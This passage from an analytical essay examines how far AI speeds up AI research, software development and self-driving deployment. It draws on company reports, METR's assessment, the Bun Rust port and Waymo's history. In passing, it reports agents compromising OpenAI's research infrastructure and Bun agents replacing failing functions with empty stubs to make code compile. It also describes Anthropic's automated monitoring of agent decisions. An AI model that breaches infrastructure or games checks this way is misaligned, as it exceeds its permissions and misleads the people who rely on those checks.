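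Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the estimate for capability is less direct. It uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take skilled people, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI masters shorter tasks before longer ones, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding the part of the trend that came from growing compute, the estimated return is 3.45, well above 1.

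These central estimates are very uncertain. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A more dependable result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

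Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for experiments. Even if both returns are above 1, a shortage of compute for experiments could still stall progress, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu investigated.

### Feedback through chip design and manufacture

AI could also raise the ceiling itself by helping to provide more compute. In the production function, the ceiling is proportional to K, so twice as many chips allow twice as much research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. AI could produce better chips by doing the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Later, robots could produce more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories.

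Both processes are slower than improving software. A company can train a new model in about three months and put it to work at once. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A new factory takes years to build.

AI companies will probably also automate these jobs later than their own research, because they have complete records of that research and can test much of it on a computer. Chip engineers work for other companies, often learn their methods from more experienced colleagues, and must test their ideas on physical equipment. Manufacturing also needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other areas of AI.

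Hardware research has had high returns, however. Historically, each doubling of all its inputs has produced about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that progress would accelerate if AI fully automated software research alone. The chance rises to about 75% if AI also does the chip research and 90% if robots also make the chips. These estimates are subjective and leave out delays caused by regulation or conflict.

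If labour and compute are strong complements, the speed of AI progress would depend on how quickly factories can deliver chips. At σ = 0.5, if a company had unlimited AI researchers and its stock of chips doubled every year, its maximum pace of progress would rise from 2 to 16 times the original pace in three years, but it would have to pay for eight times as many chips. It would also have to keep enough of them for experiments. If it used them all to train larger models, and each experiment had to grow to match, it could run no more experiments than before.

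## AI systems doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

The records of the four companies end in 2024, when people at Anthropic still wrote nearly all of its code. By mid-2026 Claude wrote most of it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun publishing figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. The companies report nearly all these figures themselves, and they benefit when their models look capable. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

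### What the systems do and what people do

Improving a language model takes many steps. Researchers come up with an idea, such as a new way of mixing training data, and decide whether it is worth testing. If it is, they design an experiment, write the code, run it on many chips, find out why it crashed, and work out whether the result is real or due to chance. If the idea works, engineers build it into the next big training run. Epoch AI divided this work into more than sixty tasks in six groups and rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. OpenAI now sorts its agents' work into the same six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

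AI agents are language models that can run programs and work through many steps without waiting for instructions. They mostly handle the middle steps of the research process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this took about two hours instead of two to three days.

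OpenAI describes a similar change in *Research acceleration* (2026). Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In January, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output.

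People still do the planning. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic similarly says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals.

### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic has published several measures of the change, all self-reported.

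| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |

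Merged code is code that has passed the company's checks and become part of its main codebase. The 80% figure may be an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Company leaders have said 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

The share is weak evidence of how much faster the work goes. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed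 four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of wages, because it would probably have left the errors unfixed.

The R&D Automation Index covers more than code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, then rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. To reach AL5, it would have to notice a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all by itself.

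In August 2026, 26% of the measured work was at AL4 and none was at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so Claude was a closely directed collaborator on at least 64% of the work. The AL4 share had risen from under 1% in six months, which is very fast even if Anthropic's ratings are somewhat generous. But an AL4 task still begins with a person who knows what to ask for. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index is good evidence that staff are delegating more, but it doesn't establish whether research has sped up.

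### Why a 52-fold gain is not 52-fold progress

In one of the tests in the table, Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and has it make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

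The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the program was at the start. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training, and says the comparison between models is more informative than the factor of 52. The code for a frontier model starts out much more efficient because engineers have spent years tuning it. If such a program uses 60% of its chips' maximum speed, perfect tuning can make it at most 1.67 times as fast.

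The test also covers only one step of a research project. Somebody has already chosen the goal and the measure of success, and a faster program doesn't help with either choice. If the other steps take up nine-tenths of a project, finishing this one instantly would save only a tenth of the time.

Short tests with clear scores may also make AI systems in general look more capable than they are. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research in practice, and proposes tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time. METR partly addresses the shortness of tests by measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Anthropic cites four-minute software tasks for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12-hour ones for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the upper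 end of what its tasks could measure.

### Can the systems choose what to try?

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

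This test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had made mistakes. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model like this could give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, but a research group that always followed its advice would often abandon a good plan for a worse one.

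Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project. In April 2026 it reported giving a team of them an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments, shared their findings and reached 97%.

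The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours and cost their employer $200 an hour, their week cost $16,000. On those assumptions, the agents cost slightly more but made much more progress. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size production models.

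In another experiment, from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they were given. A perfect score is impressive, but it doesn't show how much harder a problem they could have handled. It is also a poor basis for comparing them with people, unless people worked on the same ten failures with similar time and compute.

The agents do worse when experienced researchers, rather than a scoring program, judge their work. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects, and the researchers behind those projects rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, but these researchers knew their questions well and had no need to make the agents look good. By contrast, Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review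 at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though that is a lower standard than satisfying people who have worked on the same question.

Anthropic argues that AI systems' weak judgement may matter less than it seems, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. This is plausible and resembles Hanson's view that useful tools need thousands of small improvements. Claude is already good at fixing what breaks. But making a system larger takes chips, so a company that fixes problems faster will need more compute sooner for its next attempt.

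### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

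OpenAI supports the claim with data on how its own researchers use agents. It had an AI system sort the tasks by how long they would take a person and judge whether the agent succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The agents' unaided success rate on these tasks was therefore less than half the overall rate. These tasks are also much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition, and the company says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. This is consistent with the word "intern", since interns need supervision, but it means that each long task still takes up some of a researcher's attention.

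The upward trend is also open to dispute. Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's data in September and read the trend as flat. OpenAI's graph leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and researchers have been giving the agents harder work over time, so the success rate could overstate or understate the agents' progress. Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, write that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

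### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Companies care most about whether all this help produces better models sooner. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

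In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. That month, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI systems to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

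The most thorough outside check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and saw signs that fully autonomous AI work would soon contribute more.

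This finding and the Opus 5.5 card are both consistent with AI making progress much faster but not twice as fast. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, and AI caused between half and all of the additional 0.9, then AI alone made progress about 1.45 to 1.9 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. But METR's interval extends well above two, and its newest data came from models that Anthropic had not released.

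Including those unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also makes it much harder to argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change in pace, a reading that Mowshowitz says the public models alone could support. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had not worked on the study, concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

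Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

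The role of compute is especially hard to judge. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and if much of the increase went to experiments, some of the progress may have come from running more of them. METR saw internal data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its judgement deserves considerable weight, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

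Staff estimates are much higher than these figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though the company suspected this was too high. By the time of METR's study, people using the strongest internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Part of the gap arises because METR's 1.9 is an average over a year, while the 12 describes the latest model. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But a researcher could be 12 times as productive at writing and debugging code while the company's models improve only twice as fast, if something else now limits progress.

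### Compute, review and waiting

The agents have replaced a lot of typing and debugging with computing. By mid-August, the median user of agents in OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, or $144,000 over a working year of 240 days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.7 million a year, and would use the equivalent of DeepSeek-R1's $294,000 computing bill in 42 days. OpenAI's real cost is probably lower, because customer prices usually include a profit margin. Even so, the agents used by its heaviest users may cost as much as the researchers themselves.

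Across the organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. As recently as May, agents had worked less in total than people.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. If they ran day and night, they worked as many hours as 126,000 people on a 40-hour week. At $22.50 an hour, the rate in the April experiment, they would cost $5.9 billion a year, although agents on routine jobs may be much cheaper than ones running experiments. Not all of those hours are useful work, since some agents fail, wait for results or repeat what another has done. Even so, METR estimates that the pace of progress has less than doubled, which is a small gain for so much added labour. A shortage of chips, the issue behind the estimates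 of σ, may explain only part of this, because the agents still can't do every job a researcher does.

Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. The company responded by having another copy of Claude read every proposed change. In a test on past failures, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on the company's chatbot site before they reached users. Automated review therefore reduces the need for human checking but does not eliminate it.

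The agents also need supervision, and Anthropic has automated most of it because human attention is scarce. Mint reports that an automatic monitor examined more than a billion of the agents' decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed only about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

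Anthropic also reports a surge in new projects and tools, far more than it has the capacity to pursue. METR nevertheless saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as others disappear. Its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its supply of chips had also grown, so it can't attribute the whole increase to the agents.

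An interruption at OpenAI suggests that chips were in short supply. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used in training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it further restricted work on the unreleased Astra model because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the allocation of chips to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

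These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's staff found other work for nearly all of the released chips within a week, whereas many would have stood idle if the company had been short of researchers or ideas. Some of that work may not have been very valuable, and one week at one company is weak evidence, but it suggests that even with agents writing the code, OpenAI's researchers had more experiments waiting than their chips could run.

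## Coding agents: from more code to released software

Most software developers can test an idea without thousands of chips or a factory, and a computer can check much of their work within minutes without putting anyone at risk. If AI makes further development cheap anywhere, it should do so in software. Coding agents have greatly increased the amount of code people produce, but the gain shrinks at each step between writing code and getting people to use it.

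### The Bun port

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. The agents took 11 days to do work that Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year.

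Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. His account therefore also advertises his employer's product, though outsiders have confirmed parts of it.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, he started them on all 1,448. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, scripts that hand out tasks to groups of agents, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. One copy wrote the code. Two others saw only the changes and had instructions to assume the code was wrong and find the bugs. A fourth applied the corrections.

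Writing the code took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked at that point. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and ran Bun's tests repeatedly until they all passed on six platforms. Sumner watched for problems throughout. Early on, agents undid each other's work, and when he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the failing functions with empty ones. He usually responded by changing their instructions and letting them redo the work.

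The agents could work this quickly because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Bun also had about 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked on both versions. They gave the agents clear feedback, like the feedback DeepSeek's R1-Zero got from problems with known answers. Sumner and his team had also spent five years deciding what Bun should do and finding users for it. Somebody starting a new product has no earlier program, tests or users to build on.

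The port cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers, or 31 cents per line of the original. If the three engineers had each cost $200,000 a year, their version would have cost $600,000, so the agents were nearly three-quarters cheaper, not counting Sumner's time and the test machines. However, he says the team would never have given up a year of other work for a rewrite, so the agents made a new project worthwhile but saved few wages that anyone would have paid.

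### From the port to a stable release

By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 things the port had broken and had fixed them all. In one case, an agent had left a temporary value in the code that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The team also put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and set up automated tests that feed Bun unusual input around the clock. When the tests find a bug, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it.

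The Bun team released the first stable version in Rust on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026), 14 weeks after Sumner had added the port to Bun's main code. Writing the Rust code took about 2 of the 109 days between the start of the project and the release. Some of the wait had other causes, because the release also contained many new features, and Anthropic had been using the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code contained the Rust version by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the program.

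Two weeks after the stable release, an update fixed another 202 issues. Its release notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), describe several as new in version 1.4.0 but don't state whether the port caused them. The port also fixed old problems. Prisma, a database software company, ran a script that made the last Zig version use more and more memory until the system shut it down. On the Rust version, memory use stayed at about 118 megabytes.

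### A company that set out to double its output

Few programming jobs come with a complete working version to copy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) stud了ied more ordinary work by following 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before merging.

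By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain was about 12% when developers first adopted the tools, and it grew as they used them more.

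The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give average gains of just 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

Developers probably did more work and didn't just split it into smaller pull requests to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But AI helped much less with old code. Adopting it raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant.

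Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even $856 a month is far less than a second developer's salary. The company didn't limit its developers' AI use and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

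Reviewing all this code became a problem, as it did at Anthropic. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company shifted much of the checking to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote comments | 39% | 21% |
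| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's. That comparison is between different authors, and people may give some agents simpler tasks, so differences in the work may explain the conflicting results.

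The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and his colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the new code will be to maintain, so the full harm from checking less of it may appear later.

### From code to releases and users

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to the release of new versions. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users now use AI privately. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI to check that it didn't produce the gains.

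The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of releases may understate the gain. If developers merge 2.5 times as many pull requests into 1.3 times as many releases, each release contains nearly twice as many changes. A team that publishes an update every month could improve its product much faster without publishing more often.

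Demirer and colleagues also looked for an effect on users in four software marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase on any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones, but the data can't separate these explanations. The data also exclude improvements to existing apps and software that companies build for themselves.

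### The arithmetic of partial speed-ups

Much of the gap between code and releases is what we should expect when only part of a job gets faster. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a software project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 70% + 3% = 73% of its former time, so it goes 1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to explain why adding processors to a computer speeds up only part of its work. In general,

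speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets.

| Coding's share of the project | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 2.17 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.26 times | 10 times |

In the first row, even a perfect coding agent would add little to the speedup from a good one. Making everything else twice as fast would raise the total speedup from 1.37 to 2.63 times. The formula assumes that the amount of other work stays the same, but more code usually means more to review.

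As a rough check, the formula matches Demirer and colleagues' results (2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases) if coding makes up about 36% of the work. They used a more flexible model, in which extra code can partly replace human effort at later stages. They estimated an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25, which makes code and human effort strong complements. With that σ and equal weights, the production function used earlier for researchers and chips implies that unlimited code would raise output at any one stage by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

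An agent might write an appointment system for a chain of dental clinics in an afternoon, but work would remain before the clinics could use it. Somebody still has to find out which treatments can overlap and how to handle missed appointments. The clinics have to grant access to medical records and connect the program to their billing software. A person may want to check the parts that could expose private data, and some company has to accept liability if that data is exposed. The receptionists then have to switch from the old system to the new one.

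### Can agents do the rest?

Supporters of the cheap-development view can reply that agents will take over most of these stages too. In the Bun port, AI already did most of the review as well as the writing. Demirer and colleagues' estimates also suggest that the newer agents help with later stages, whereas autocomplete helps only with writing code. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents working alongside developers raised them by a further 20%. As agents take over more stages, f rises, and so does the ceiling in Amdahl's formula.

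I find this reply strongest for work inside a company's own computers, such as review and integration, and weaker where somebody outside has to agree. An agent can draft a contract or answer a hospital's security questions, but it can't make the hospital sign, and a customer who wants compensation needs a person or company to hold responsible. More capable agents might speed up these decisions without making them instant.

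Another reply is that companies take time to reorganise around any new technology. He and his colleagues compare their results with the slow gains from computers between the 1970s and the 1990s, when heavy spending raised productivity only in companies that also changed how they worked and trained their staff. The company they studied had unlimited AI tools and a public target, but it still needed ten months to double its output and had to rebuild its review process. A company that gives its staff agents but keeps its weekly approval meeting may see little benefit until it changes the meeting.

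### A temporary lag or a lasting limit

Slow adjustment can explain almost any disappointing result, so we need evidence that could count against it. If slow adjustment is the problem, releases from developers who adopted agents early should keep increasing, even if their tools stop improving. Companies that reorganised should also pull ahead of those that only bought subscriptions. If there is a lasting limit, releases should level off while the amount of code keeps growing.

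Existing studies can't yet show how much of the gain came from practice and how much from better AI. He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, but better models came out during the same months. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found one as large as those after model launches, so their data can't separate the two effects. Comparing many companies that adopt the same model at different times would help.

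Researchers could spend several years tracking how much people use the apps launched since mid-2025. If people are slow to find them, their use should catch up, but if most are poor, it never will. Updates to established software would provide another test. Because anyone can publish a trivial program, *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) looks at how often developers update the 15,000 most downloaded Python packages. The content of the updates would matter as well as their number.

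Companies could test whether low-risk changes need human review by choosing some at random, merging half of them after AI review alone, and comparing the two groups' failures and repair costs over the next year. If the groups did equally well, companies could stop having people review such changes. If the AI-reviewed changes failed more often or cost more to repair, companies would have to keep paying people to check the code until the agents improved.

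## Waymo: from a working self-driving car to a taxi service

Software that drives a taxi needs cars, depots and permission to use the road, while purely digital software can reach its users over the internet. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. By late 2010 its cars had completed ten chosen routes in California, each about 100 miles long, without the person at the wheel taking over. In 2016 the project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, ten years after the cars completed those routes.

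### From 55 cars to 4,488

The service grew slowly at first. Waymo (2023) reported passing one million miles with nobody at the wheel in January 2023. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) reports 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. By May 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 rides a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). State data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) show 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone that September, or about 357,000 a week.

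Google had 55 self-driving cars in early 2016. The Verge (2024) put Waymo's fleet at around 300 cars each in San Francisco and Phoenix, its two main markets. By November 2026 the company had 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities with the service after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened that September.

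Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's total cost. Waymo's funding rounds between 2020 and 2024 raised about $11 billion, partly from Alphabet, which had already paid for the first eleven years. According to a caption in Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, the company was seeking over $15 billion more, at a valuation near $100 billion. Its cars were already carrying passengers in several cities by then, so growth was still expensive in total, whether or not the cost of each new city had fallen.

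### What filled the interval

The 2010 car could handle routes that its team had selected, with a person ready to take over. A taxi also has to handle events that might never occur on those routes. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 900,000 miles in a lifetime, so fewer than one driver in ten will ever see an event that happens once in ten million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so they would have encountered such an event about every 20 days.

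Some of these events are hard to list in advance. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. In Austin, people complained that the cars failed to yield to school buses.

The cars detect hazards with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo is now on the sixth generation of this system. The cars also carry detailed maps, which staff must make before the service opens and update when roads change. If a car can't interpret a scene, it can send a request for more information to a person in a remote-assistance centre. Waymo says remote assistance has been part of the design since the beginning and has helped the company expand safely.

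When a test driver took over, engineers could use simulation to learn what the car would have done otherwise and whether it would have hit anything. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) analyses 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators and counts simulated collisions along with real ones.

Waymo also had to develop the physical service. Staff charge, clean and repair the cars at depots, and California requires one permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and another from the commission that regulates taxi services. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. If exactly half were empty, the fare for each mile with a passenger would have to cover two miles of driving.

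### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers.

Suppose the cars cause λ deaths per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn). If that chance is only 5% and no death occurs, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ. This gives

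e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

At one death per 100 million miles, the company needs about 300 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles when they made this calculation, less than half a per cent of the total needed. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken 12.5 years to cover the distance.

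After a fatal crash, the proof takes longer but is still possible. The table applies the same 95% standard to a benchmark of one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes observed | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

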